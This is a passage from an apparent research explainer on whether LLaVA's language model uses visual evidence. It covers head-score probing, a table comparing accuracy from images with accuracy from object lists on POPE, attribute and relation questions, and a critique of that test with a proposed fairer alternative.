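Theodoridis and colleagues trained a sparse classifier on the scores that the head gives to all of its roughly 150,000 words. In several cases, a few words similar in meaning to the answers, such as variants of "none", closed most of the gap between the probe and the model. The evidence had therefore passed through the head, but some of it ended up in the scores of words other than "Yes" and "No". They used only 24 images per class, and in other cases the classifier found no useful words or chose unrelated ones.

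### Is a list of objects a fair substitute for an image?

Jing and colleagues also ran their object-list test on questions about attributes and relations, adding the attributes and relations in the image to the text. The table compares LLaVA's accuracy when given the image with its language model's accuracy when given the text.

| Questions | 7B, image | 7B, text | 13B, image | 13B, text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
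| POPE, random | 87.4% | 100.0% | 91.3% | 99.7% |
| POPE, adversarial | 85.1% | 99.7% | 84.3% | 99.3% |
| Attributes | 64.7% | 68.3% | 56.0% | 75.4% |
| Relations | 67.6% | 63.2% | 56.4% | 84.3% |

The POPE results show that the language model can interpret the question and answer "No" when the evidence is clear, even for objects that usually appear in such scenes. Its language prior therefore doesn't override every kind of evidence.

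That conclusion doesn't follow, because the list makes the task much easier. To answer "Is there a fork in the image?", the model only has to check whether the word "fork" occurs earlier in the text. The list is complete and has no uncertain entries, so if the word is missing, the answer is no. With an image, the model has to compare the word with hundreds of vectors that barely resemble word vectors, and weigh faint evidence against how likely the object is in that scene. A language model could match words perfectly and still do poorly with images.

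The results for attributes and relations support this objection. For these, the model has to connect an object with its color or with another object, so finding one word is not enough. Accuracy from text was only 63% to 84%, and on relations the smaller model did worse with the text than with the image.

POPE's labels also favor the list, because both come from MSCOCO's annotations. Where the annotations are wrong, a model that reads the list gets credit for repeating the mistake, while a model that sees the photograph correctly loses points. Some of the gap between image and text therefore comes from annotation errors.

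A fairer test would give the language model text with the same amount of evidence as the image tokens. A researcher could train probes on the projector's output and list their predictions, including mistakes and confidence levels, such as "fork: 60%". If the language model answered much better from this list than from the image, it would be failing to use evidence that a probe can read from its input. If it did equally well from both, its performance would more likely be limited by the evidence itself.
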